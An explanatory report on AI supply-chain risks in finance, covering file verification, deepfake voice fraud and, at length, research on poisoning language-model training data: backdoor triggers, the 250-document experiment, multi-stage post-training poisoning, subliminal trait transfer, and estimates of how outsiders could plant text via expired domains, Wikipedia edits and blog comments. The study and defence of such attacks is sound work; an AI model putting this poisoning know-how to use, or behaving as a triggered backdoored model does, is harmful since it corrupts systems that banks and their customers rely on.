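# Securing the AI supply chain: poisoned training data, tampered models and deepfake impersonation in finance

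## What goes into an AI system, and what there is to verify

The AI supply chain consists of the data, models, software and infrastructure that outside parties supply for an AI system. Few organisations that use AI build it entirely themselves. A bank that gives its staff an AI assistant will often start from a model that another organisation trained, on text that neither of them wrote, and run it with software from many other suppliers. An attacker who corrupts one of these inputs can alter the assistant without breaking into the bank. Generative AI has added a related danger, because staff also act on what they hear on the phone and see on video calls, and software can now imitate a particular person's voice or face well enough to deceive them.

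The Coalition for Secure AI, an open project under the standards body OASIS, divides the supply chain into data, model, application and infrastructure in *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025). Data is what a model learns from. The model is the trained network and the choices that went into training it. The application connects the model to users and other systems, and the infrastructure is the underlying computing, storage and networking. The parts overlap, since the coalition also counts training data as part of the model. The division is still useful because a bank may well get each part from a different supplier, and a fault in one part can spread to the rest.

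### From web text to a bank assistant

Suppose a bank wants an assistant to answer staff questions about its payment rules. It starts from an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download. Many such models come without their training data, so it is hard to tell who supplied what. Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, is an exception because its developers released the data and code for every stage.

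The first stage is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how its developers built theirs. They started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Filters for spam, length, repetition and language removed 84.6% of them, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. The final training mix contained 5.93 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Of these, 76.1% came from Common Crawl pages, 13.6% from academic PDFs, about 7% from code on GitHub, and 0.04% from Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks.

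So people with no connection to the developer wrote almost all of the model's training data. Some of the filtering also relied on outsiders' work. The team trained its quality filter on public collections of chats and answers that others had compiled, and used Google's Gemma 3 models to find PDFs containing personal information. These filters mainly catch bad writing, junk and private data. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), the Australian government's cyber security agency, treats poor data and poisoned data as separate risks, because only poisoning is deliberate. An attacker can write a planted page well, and a quality filter would probably not reject it.

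Pretraining produces weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The larger Olmo 3 model has about 32 billion of them. Training repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights to improve the model's predictions, and nobody sets them by hand. What the model has learned is spread across all of them. A programmer can open a payment system's source code and find the line that sets a transfer limit, but a file of weights has no such line, which is a large part of why tampering with a model is hard to spot.

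Ettinger and colleagues then continued training on a smaller, more selective mix of 100 billion tokens, a step they call midtraining. About 6% of this mix was question-and-answer material derived from Reddit. It also included reasoning text generated by other developers' models, such as QwQ, Gemini and Llama Nemotron. A model can therefore inherit properties from other models whose training its developer did not control.

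Post-training turns the result into an assistant. The Olmo team first trained the model on example conversations, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. For the 32-billion-weight reasoning model, all the stages took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million, based on $2 per processor-hour and excluding earlier research. A bank that wants help with payment rules has little reason to repeat this process.

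Model hubs are sites where developers publish models and others download them. The largest, Hugging Face, holds more than two million models, according to *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026). A download usually contains more than the model's weights. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that users also load tokenizers (which cut text into tokens), adapters (small sets of extra weights that modify a model), loading scripts and third-party software packages, and that an attacker can tamper with any of these.

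A study of public code suggests that developers do not routinely verify the models they download. Nguyen and colleagues took 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security company's scans had flagged as unsafe and searched for their names in public code on GitHub. They found 3,757 of them (22.1%) in more than 5,000 repositories. They also found 419 models that other people had fine-tuned from flagged ones, so a user can inherit a problem from a model they never chose. When they analysed recurring patterns in how Python code used the flagged models, they saw no sign that anyone verified where a model came from. Public code is an imperfect guide to banks, which may run their checks elsewhere, and a file can be flagged as unsafe without being an attack.

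The bank now has a general assistant that has no information about its payment rules. The bank may train the model further on its own records, some of which contain text that customers wrote. It will probably also add retrieval, in which software searches the bank's documents for relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question. The Coalition for Secure AI counts the search software, the database, the input and output filters and the access controls as further parts of the supply chain, each with its own dependencies. Then the assistant goes live. Someone who sounds like the finance director requests an urgent transfer by phone, and a payments clerk asks the assistant whether the transfer needs a second approval.

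### Hashes, signatures and cloned voices

Checking files relies largely on two old cryptographic tools. The first is the hash, a short fingerprint of a file. NIST's *Hash Functions*, a reference page from the US standards institute, defines a hash algorithm as one that maps a message of any length to a digest of fixed length. The common algorithm SHA-256 turns any input, whether one sentence or a whole model, into 256 bits. With a sound algorithm, nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same hash, or make a second file that matches the hash of an existing one. The bank can therefore compute the hash of the file it received and compare it with the hash the developer published. If the hashes match, the files are the same.

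An attacker who takes over the download page can replace both the model and its published hash, so the replacement model will pass the hash check.

A signer creates a digital signature with software that combines a secret key with the file's hash. Anyone with the matching public key, which the signer publishes, can check the signature. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, this provides assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards. Both assurances depend on the signer having kept the secret key private and on the bank knowing whose public key it holds.

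A deepfake is audio, image or video that someone has used AI to make or alter so that it looks or sounds like a real person or event. A voice clone is an audio deepfake. Software takes a recording of someone speaking, captures what is distinctive about the voice, and uses it to generate speech the person never said. This takes only seconds of audio, which is easy to find online for most executives, according to OSFI's *FIFAI II*, a report on a 2025 workshop that Canada's banking regulator sponsored with the country's finance department and a research institute. An ordinary phone call comes with no signature from the speaker, so the clerk who answers can judge the caller only by the sound of the voice and what the caller appears to know.

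### Five things a check can establish

People often call a file, a model or a caller "verified" without saying what they verified. There are at least five possibilities.

| Property | What is true if the check succeeds | A typical check |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | The file is the same as it was at some earlier point | Comparing hashes |
| Provenance | A particular party made it, from particular materials, in a particular way | Checking a signed record of how someone built it |
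| Behaviour | The model responds in a certain way to certain inputs | Running test questions |
| Identity | The person speaking is who they appear to be | Calling back on a number already on file |
| Authorisation | This person or system may carry out this act | Comparing a payment with the requester's approval limit |

Integrity is the easiest property to establish, but also the one most easily overrated. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that checksums (hashes used to check integrity) and signatures verify a dataset only against its source, and do not cover changes made before publication. If an attacker poisons the data before the publisher computes the hash, every download will still match. A recording of a cloned voice can likewise pass an integrity check, because it may not have been altered since the fraudster made it. Integrity checks can also miss tampering when they cover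 the wrong part of a system. A malicious adapter can change what a model does without altering the base weights, so a bank that hashes only those weights will not detect the change.

Knowing where something came from does not establish how it will behave either. On May 11, 2026, attackers ran their own code inside the build process of TanStack, a family of software packages, and published 84 malicious package files through that process. The attack spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI developer Mistral. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), an analysis by the project behind a widely used standard for build records, explains that the malicious TanStack files had valid signed records that correctly identified their repository and workflow.

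Such records can still narrow an investigation considerably. In 2024, attackers published malicious releases of Ultralytics, an AI software library. PyPI (2024), the main public index of Python packages, reported that the records let investigators establish that the first of these releases had gone out through the project's own publishing workflow, not through a stolen access token.

Good behaviour is weak evidence of a model's integrity or provenance. The Australian Signals Directorate describes malware that attackers hide in a model's weights or metadata, where antivirus software may not scan, while the model still performs as expected. Our imagined bank could ask such a model a thousand questions about payment rules, get correct answers to all of them, and still have hostile code on its servers. Tests also cover only the inputs that someone thought to try, so a model can pass every ordinary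 test and still contain a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

The last two properties matter most for payments. Suppose the clerk calls the finance director back on a known number and the director confirms the request. This establishes the director's identity, but the payment is still not permitted if it exceeds the director's limit or if the bank's rules require a second signature for a new payee. A real director can also be mistaken, dishonest or under pressure.

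An action can also have valid permission without being what the organisation intended. In the TanStack case, attackers took a valid access token from the build machine's memory and used it to publish releases. The package registry accepted them because the token carried permission to publish, although TanStack's developers had not intended the releases. Similarly, a payment system can accept a fraudulent transfer when an authorised clerk acts on a false instruction and enters an amount within the clerk's limit.

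### Whether a deepfake call is a supply-chain attack

Deepfake impersonation is not a supply-chain attack in the usual software sense. US government guidance, as summarised by SecurityWeek, describes a software supply-chain attack as one in which attackers compromise a vendor's environment and poison its software before it reaches customers. *Defending Against Software Supply Chain Attacks*, from the US cyber security agency CISA, describes updates being compromised in the same way, before the patch enters the customer's network. A NIST glossary entry likewise refers to implants and other vulnerabilities inserted before installation. A fraudster who phones a clerk in the finance director's voice has not compromised a vendor or inserted anything into a product, and the bank need not even use AI. Poisoned software can also reach every customer of a vendor, whereas a call targets one organisation.

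This objection is correct as a matter of definition, and calling deepfake fraud a supply-chain attack would blur a useful term. But there is a practical reason to study the threats together, which is that the same institutions face all of them. At the workshop that OSFI reported on, 56 experts from finance, government, universities and technology companies discussed deepfake fraud, data poisoning and dependence on outside AI suppliers as parts of one security problem. Asked about the sector's most acute AI-related challenges, 71% of participants chose social engineering (deceiving people into doing something harmful), 40% chose deepfake identity fraud and 10% chose attacks on models. These answers, from a single workshop in May 2025, give some idea of what worried participants but are not based on loss figures.

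The attacks also work in a similar way, because in each one someone accepts a counterfeit based on where it seems to come from. A developer trains on a poisoned page because it arrives through the usual web crawl, a bank installs a tampered model because it appears under a developer's name, and an employee sends a transfer because the voice sounds like the director's. Some of the remedies overlap too. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance on AI datasets cites Content Credentials, which attach a record of origin to images, audio and video, as a practical example of provenance.

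Checking a caller differs from checking a model because the caller can pressure the clerk to act quickly. A bank can quarantine a model for a week while software checks every file, but a caller can say that the deal closes in an hour and have an answer ready when the clerk hesitates.

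## Data poisoning: how planted examples change a model

Data poisoning means planting examples in a model's training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The attacker only has to get some text into the training set, and the developer's own training then changes the weights.

Two other problems resemble data poisoning. One is bad data that nobody planted. It can harm a model just as much, and a developer often cannot tell it from poison by reading it. The other is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads while it is in use. Suppose a customer's email contains an instruction to reveal account details, and the bank's assistant follows it. The attack does not change the model's weights, and it ends when the bank deletes the email. If the attacker wrote the email hoping the bank would train on it, the email is poison, and deleting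 it after training will not undo its effect.

Attackers can poison data with different aims. The crudest is to make a model worse at everything. Another is to shift what a model claims or prefers, so that ordinary users get slanted answers. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes poisoned data that made models favour the United Kingdom, Catholicism, Ronald Reagan or Stalin. A third aim is to plant a backdoor, which changes only the model's answers to inputs that contain a trigger the attacker has chosen.

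Ordinary testing is much better at revealing general damage than at revealing a backdoor. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) used simple image classifiers to compare backdoors with label flipping, in which the attacker mislabels training examples. The backdoors worked on at least 96.7% of images containing the trigger in every condition. On a standard set of handwritten digits, accuracy on ordinary images changed by at most 1.15 percentage points, so someone who checked only accuracy would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

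### How a trigger becomes a habit

At each position in a training document, the model gives every possible next token a probability. The training software computes a loss, which is high if the model gave the actual next token a low probability. It then adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss and moves on to the next batch of documents.

Suppose one document contains an ordinary paragraph, then a strange word that serves as the trigger, then gibberish. The ordinary paragraph has much the same effect as any other text. After the strange word, the model gives normal prose a high probability and the gibberish a very low one, so the loss and the resulting adjustment are both large.

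The weights can change in two ways that lower this loss. The model could become more likely to produce gibberish everywhere, or only after the strange word. Producing gibberish everywhere would raise the loss on every clean document, so further training on clean text gradually reverses that change. Producing it only after the strange word does not raise the loss on clean documents, because the word does not occur in them, so clean text leaves that change mostly intact. After enough poisoned documents, the model tends to produce gibberish when the trigger word appears.

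Clean data helps the attacker in one way, by keeping the backdoor hidden. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs (further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset) intended to plant hidden tool calls, which are commands a model sends to other software. The benign examples limited the tool calls to certain conditions. When poisoned examples outnumbered benign ones, the backdoor was no longer hidden.

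*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) mathematically analyzes a single artificial neuron trained on synthetic data. It derives how strong a trigger must be, relative to the rest of the input, when the attacker controls a share π of the examples. If the neuron cannot learn new features, the required strength grows as π^(−1/2). If it can, it learns to detect the trigger, and the required strength grows only as π^(−1/4). Cutting the poisoned share by a factor of 10,000 then requires a trigger 10 times as strong, compared with 100 times without feature learning. The paper offers this as a reason why large models need no more poison than small ones. However, the result explains only why diluting the poison has little effect, not why it would have none, because the required strength still rises as the share falls.

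### The 250-document experiment

Earlier studies of poisoned pretraining assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. On this assumption, larger models would be safer because they train on more text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the assumption in what were then the largest experiments of their kind. They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights, using about 20 training tokens per weight, which earlier research had found to be an efficient use of computing power. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, which made eight combinations of model and dataset. For each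 combination, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and repeated every run with three random seeds, producing 72 models in total.

The backdoor made a model produce gibberish. Each poisoned document opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and then 400 to 900 random tokens. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it during pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests shows up only after later training has taught the model to refuse them.

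To measure whether the attack worked, the researchers gave each model 300 openings of texts it had not trained on, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. A value of 50 means that, on average, each token was as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely ones. Random tokens have a very high perplexity. The researchers counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger, which meant the text was noticeably degraded.

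The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. The models also acquired the backdoor at similar points in training, especially with 500 documents.

The poisoned documents averaged about 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to 420,000 tokens. Dividing this by the size of each training set shows how small the poison rate became:

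| Weights in the model | Training tokens (20 per weight) | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet 250 planted documents were enough for both. The threshold for this backdoor is between 100 and 250 documents. Applying that range to much larger models is an extrapolation. The pretraining mix for Olmo 3, for example, is about 23 times the size of the largest dataset in the experiment. In a smaller study, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), attack success rose steadily as models grew from 0.6 billion to 4 billion weights.

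Models learn to produce gibberish easily, so Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. To save money, they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights whose developers had published snapshots from throughout its training. In each poisoned text, a trigger of three Latin-sounding words preceded a passage translated into German. The researchers varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned texts the model had seen. The attack was also precise, since the model mostly stayed in English when given a similar phrase.

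The one exception to the pattern was that the model needed more poisoned texts when many of them sat in the same batch. The software adjusts the weights once per batch, so the researchers suspect that the attack's success depends partly on how many separate adjustments involve poisoned texts. When they used batches made up entirely of poisoned texts, strong success took about four batches. At 1,024 texts per batch, that is roughly 4,100 texts, far more than 250. The number an attacker needs may therefore depend very little on the size of the dataset, but a great deal on the behaviour being planted and how the poisoned texts are spread across batches.

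The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight assistant, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the total data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples required. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and the German backdoor, 50 to 90 poisoned examples gave an attack success rate above 80% at all three dataset sizes. A formula they fitted to these results implies that going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples adds only about five to the number of poisoned examples needed, though they warn that other formulas could fit the same data. The learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment to the model is, mattered much more than the amount of data. Lowering it by a factor of 16 raised the requirement from 20 poisoned examples to 90.

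Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors. In Pythia, the German backdoor faded slowly over at least 1,700 further steps, and backdoors that all started near 100% success faded at different speeds depending on how the researchers had mixed in the poison. In Llama, when all the poison came at the start of fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought success close to zero. This only partly fits the mechanism. If clean text never contains the trigger, training on it should not directly remove the habit, but the weights that store the habit are also used for other tasks, and training keeps changing them. Souly and colleagues did not demonstrate a complete attack in which a backdoor from pretraining survives a developer's full post-training, a question the next section covers. They also left open whether more complicated behaviours need more poison.

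### When the number matters and when the share does

The fine-tuning runs in *SilentCall* support the finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. In a model with 4 billion weights, the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, and it became common from about 1,000. There was no steady trend with the poisoned share. The threshold was several times higher than 250, which is another reason not to treat 250 as a universal constant.

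Draganov and colleagues, by contrast, found that their success in shifting a model's opinion of Catholicism without a trigger depended on the poison rate rather than the number of poisoned examples. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean.

A reader's comment on the team's follow-up post, *phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning*, offers a plausible explanation. A model that favours Catholicism in general will show it on ordinary questions, so clean examples of ordinary questions weaken the slant. Clean examples don't contain a backdoor's rare trigger, so they do little to weaken the backdoor. Nobody has yet tested this by planting the same opinion with and without a trigger while varying the number and share of planted examples separately. If the explanation is right, collecting more clean data protects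 a model fairly well against a general slant but poorly against a backdoor.

General damage to a model also appears to depend on the share of its training data that is poisoned. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, trained language models with different fractions ε of corrupted tokens and measured Δ, the relative increase in perplexity on clean text. They found that Δ ≈ C·ε^a, where C is a constant and the exponent a is not a whole number. The exponent changed with model size and training length.

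A fractional exponent is unexpected. At the weights that minimize the loss on clean data, a small change in any direction barely affects the loss, just as the ground is level at the bottom of a valley. If poison moves the weights by an amount proportional to ε, the loss should rise in proportion to ε². Halder and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the loss depends smoothly enough on the poison rate, so the dependence here must be less smooth.

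Their candidate is data with a heavy tail, in which rare and extreme examples carry much of the useful information. They built a simplified regression model in which the chance of a value above t falls as t^(−q), and in which the training procedure cuts off extreme values at some limit. A high limit keeps more of the rare clean information but gives each poisoned example more influence. With the best choice of limit, the damage depends on how much data there is per weight:

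- With a fixed ratio of weights to examples, each weight gets only a handful of clean examples. Poison hits few weights, but there is not enough clean data to outweigh it where it does. The damage grows as ε^(q/(q+2)).
- With far more examples than weights, every weight gets plenty of clean and poisoned data, and the clean data dilutes the poison. The damage grows as ε^(2−2/q).

For q = 2, the exponents are 1/2 and 1. Making the poison 100 times rarer then cuts the damage by a factor of 10 when data is scarce and by a factor of 100 when it is plentiful. Simulations of the simplified model matched both exponents. Extending the result to real language models requires assumptions that Halder and colleagues state but have not proved.

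These results are compatible with the 250-document finding because they concern a different outcome. Halder and colleagues measured how much worse a model gets on clean text, used much higher poison rates, and did not measure attack success. Souly and colleagues measured what happens after a trigger. The two outcomes need not change together, even in simple theory. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) derives that, for a given trigger strength, a larger poisoned share makes a simplified classifier perform its ordinary task less well, while its response to the trigger can increase or decrease.

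The findings are somewhat similar. In the scarce-data case, poisoned examples do damage where there is little clean data to outweigh them, and inputs containing a rare trigger are an extreme example of that scarcity. This is only an analogy, since the simplified model contains no trigger.

Researchers could test whether the two accounts are compatible by training models of several sizes, varying the number and share of poisoned documents independently, and measuring clean perplexity and attack success in each model. If both accounts are right, attack success will depend on the number of poisoned documents regardless of dataset size, while damage to performance on clean text will scale as a power of their share, with an exponent that depends on the model and the length of training. The accounts would conflict if attack success at a fixed number of poisoned documents fell once datasets grew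 large enough. If both are right, a fixed set of 250 poisoned documents becomes harder to notice as datasets grow, because the backdoor remains while the damage to performance on clean text shrinks towards zero.

### Poisoning several stages of post-training

Developers usually use different datasets for each stage of post-training, often from different suppliers. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens if an attacker poisons more than one of these datasets. They used Llama and Qwen models with 1.7 billion to 8 billion weights, and a backdoor that made the model answer harmful requests when triggered by an ordinary sentence asking for an honest answer.

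The example conversations for the first stage included 4,500 refusals of harmful requests. Poisoning 2% of these (90 examples) gave an attack success rate above 90%. The researchers then continued training on clean preference data (pairs of better and worse answers), and the success rate fell to nearly zero. A developer who tested the model at that point could easily have concluded that the backdoor was gone.

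The backdoor was only dormant, and it came back when the attacker had also swapped the better and worse answers in the preference data wherever the trigger appeared. How much each stage contributed depended on the training method. With direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model directly on the preference pairs, poisoning 1.5% of the pairs alone gave 92.8% attack success on the smallest model. Poisoning 0.5% of the refusal examples and 1% of the pairs gave 100%, while poisoning up to 4% of the refusal examples alone had no effect after clean DPO. The gain from 92.8% to 100% is modest, and the two attacks used different numbers of poisoned examples because the poisoning percentages refer to different datasets.

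The combination mattered more with PPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the developer trains a separate reward model on the pairs, then trains the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Poisoning 5% of the pairs had almost no effect on its own, and poisoned refusals followed by clean PPO had almost none either. Poisoning both the refusals and the pairs produced a strong backdoor in the larger models, but not in the smallest. A clean DPO stage between the two poisoned stages also largely suppressed the earlier backdoor, and poisoning the reward model afterwards did not revive it.

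Sanderson and colleagues conclude that testing each stage separately underestimates the danger. This holds best for a single attacker, or a group working together, who can use the same trigger in both datasets. When the researchers simulated two attackers with different triggers and no knowledge of each other, the later attacker's trigger dominated. The earlier trigger had a small effect after DPO and no measurable effect after PPO. Some newer training also has no preference pairs to poison, because software scores the answers automatically, for instance by checking the result of a calculation.

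### Subliminal learning: poison with nothing to see

In all the attacks so far except the opinion shift, someone who found a poisoned example could see that something was wrong with it. Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, is a harder case for the definition. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They throw out any answer that contains anything except numbers. Then they fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining answers and ask for its favourite animal, and the student sometimes answers "cat".

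Cloud and colleagues found that the trait passed from teacher to student when both came from the same base model, but not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. They attribute this to models with the same starting weights responding to training in similar ways. Learning to imitate the teacher's numbers moves the student's weights roughly toward the teacher's, so the student picks up some of the teacher's preference. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises later work that traced most of the effect to a few positions where teachers with different traits would have picked different tokens.

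Later studies differ on how general the effect is. Nief and colleagues call it fragile. They used LoRA, a common method that trains a small add-on, called an adapter, and leaves the original weights unchanged. The effect was strongest with mid-sized adapters and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on context. In one case, a student model trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when the test began with the same standing instructions as the training. Without instructions, the figure fell to 12.9%, not far above the untrained model's 8.9%.

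Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, got a different result with much smaller models. A preference passed on even when they trained all the weights, and between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and designs, though the effect was usually weak. With the same base model, the student ended up with a stronger preference than every comparison model in 97% of training runs, with a typical gain of 35 percentage points. When starting weights and data order both differed, this happened in 19% of runs, with a typical gain of less than one point. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after training long enough to damage the students' general language ability.

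That contradicts *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), which argues that shared starting weights are required, but it is easier to reconcile with studies that simply found no transfer. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), for example, tried three animals in both directions between an OLMo and a Qwen model and concluded that nothing had transferred. A test of that size could easily miss a very weak effect. On present evidence, a shared base model makes a very large difference but is not strictly necessary.

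The traits passed on can be more harmful than a fondness for cats. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, then trained a student on the teacher's number sequences, which contained no names and no French. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none of those with men's names. So a backdoor can spread through data that contains neither its trigger nor its behaviour. The transfer was partial, and the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each position, which an ordinary text dataset does not include. When the researchers used only the numbers, with a different kind of teacher, they trained on 4.5 million sequences.

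Draganov and colleagues adapted the idea into a more practical attack. They asked a teacher model that favoured, say, the United Kingdom to give very short answers to ordinary requests, such as converting a temperature or explaining a technical term. They then removed every answer that about 100 search patterns or another model flagged as connected to the United Kingdom. Models from other families trained on the remaining answers still picked up the preference. In a test with Reagan as the target, Qwen3-14B named him as a favourite in 96% of answers and Llama-3.1-8B in 74%, while models trained on clean data never did. The effect varied by target, and Qwen3-14B reached only 12% for Catholicism.

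Filtering did not stop the attack. A model given a full description of the attack and its target flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples. Paraphrasing every answer with another model weakened the attack in many cases but did not reliably remove it. Draganov and colleagues do not know what carries the preference. They suspect that different models learn similar associations between a topic and subtle word choices, which would be a different mechanism from the one in the number experiments. In most of these tests, the biased teacher generated every example in the dataset, so the results are weak evidence of what an attacker could do by adding only a few hundred documents to a web crawl.

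Subliminal learning counts as data poisoning only if someone causes it deliberately. An attacker who picks a teacher model with a hidden preference and publishes its output as training data is poisoning that data. A developer who trains on the output of a model whose bias nobody had noticed may end up with the same student model, but there was no attack. The examples could be identical in both cases. A definition that required each poisoned example to look wrong would exclude the attack, and a developer who relied on reading the examples would not notice it.

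This makes it more important to know which model produced a dataset. Olmo 3's developers, for instance, named the outside models that generated some of their reasoning text. With such a record, a developer can check whether the source model shares a base model with the one being trained. The developer can also test the source model for unwanted behaviour, though this cannot rule out traits that nobody thought to test for.

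## Whether an outsider can poison a real training set

The researchers who planted a backdoor with 250 documents added those documents to the training data themselves. An outsider has to get them there through the web. The argument that this is practical rests on three premises:

- An outsider can place text on pages that developers' crawlers collect.
- Enough of that text survives the processing that turns web pages into training data.
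- Its effect on the model outlasts post-training on clean data.

Experiments support each premise, but for different kinds of poison. None of the main studies followed a single kind from a live web page to a finished assistant.

### Getting text onto pages that crawlers collect

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider can poison a training set. One uses expired domains. Some image datasets contain only captions and web addresses, and each user downloads the images themselves. When a domain's owner stops paying for it, anyone can buy it and choose what later users download from it. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would buy control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million captioned images. They bought six domains from each of ten datasets, served no images from them, and over six months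 counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

Some attacks need less than 0.01% of the training data. The researchers replaced 1,000 images (0.00025%) in a private copy of LAION-400M and trained an image model on the result. The attack changed how the model classified a chosen image 60% of the time. They also searched two datasets for signs of an earlier attack and found only a domain speculator serving advertisements.

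An attacker could also poison training data through Wikipedia. Developers train on periodic snapshots of the encyclopedia. Editors often undo vandalism within minutes, but a bad edit that is live when the snapshot software reaches the page stays in that snapshot permanently. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could predict the snapshot schedule well enough to get edits into 6.5% of English articles. Their estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. The researchers made no edits, and they expected bans and limits on rapid editing to keep a real attacker well below these figures.

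Both routes now look fairly limited. Six of the image datasets have since published hashes, which stop the expired-domain attack if the downloading software checks them. Wikipedia could delay each snapshot by a day while trusted moderators correct it, which the researchers estimate would raise the share of bad edits caught from about 50% to 90%. Wikipedia is also only a tiny part of a training set like Olmo 3's.

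In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) identified public comment sections as a way to plant text in the rest of the web. They examined 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl release and found comments on 3.4% of them. To avoid harming real sites, they posted only to copies of the blogging software WordPress on their own machines. The planted comments appeared in the page and in the text extracted from it.

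The 3.4% figure probably overstates the share of pages where an outsider could post. In a larger sample of 372,883 pages with comment systems, only 84,429 (23%) accepted comments from people without an account. A saved page also does not show whether the site filters spam, or whether a moderator would delete the comment before the crawler returned.

### How much planted text survives filtering

Graf and colleagues estimate the chance that an attempt on a randomly chosen page ends up in the training data by multiplying three probabilities:

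P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(extraction keeps the comment) × P(filters keep the page)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

The second and third numbers come from a simulation. The researchers replaced the real comments on saved pages with planted questions and answers averaging about 38 words, then ran the pages through the open software that prepared Olmo 3's training data. Text extraction, which discards menus and other clutter, kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Simple rules about length, repetition and symbols then passed 28.8% of the pages, a test for English passed 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier passed 47.1% of the pages that remained. Together, these three filters let through 5.5%.

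An attacker would therefore have to try about 190,000 pages (250 / 0.0013) to get 250 planted comments into the data. Most of those attempts would fail because the page has no comments, so only about 6,300 comments would be posted. If the attacker uses only pages that accept comments without an account, and those pages survive filtering equally well, the number of pages to try rises to about 820,000. Automated software could try either number of pages, at least on sites that do not block it.

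The filters remove nearly 95% of the pages with planted comments, mostly for reasons unrelated to the poison. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, not much more than the 5.5% for pages with planted ones. The filters score each page as a whole, so a short comment below an article barely changes the score. When Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1 revise planted comments over several rounds, using the filter results as feedback, survival did not improve significantly. The choice of page seems to matter more than the wording of the comment.

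The estimate does not establish the cost of a working backdoor, however, because nobody has shown that 250 planted comments would be enough. Each comment has around 50 tokens in all, whereas each of the 250 documents in the earlier experiment contained hundreds of tokens of gibberish.

Gibberish is also the kind of poison that some developers would remove by accident. To improve the quality of web text, they have a language model rewrite it in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o-mini on pages that had already passed the filters:

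| Planted content | Share of documents where it survived rewriting |
|---|---|
| Random characters after a trigger | 1.2% |
| A question repeated word for word after a trigger | 1.0% |
| Trigger attached to a harmful answer | 6.7% |
| Claim that one company is better than another | 65.3% |

The harmful answers survived in 70% of documents, so rewriting mainly removed the strange strings. It protects well against backdoors with an odd-looking trigger but poorly against opinions in ordinary prose, and it does not protect any data that a developer leaves in its original form.

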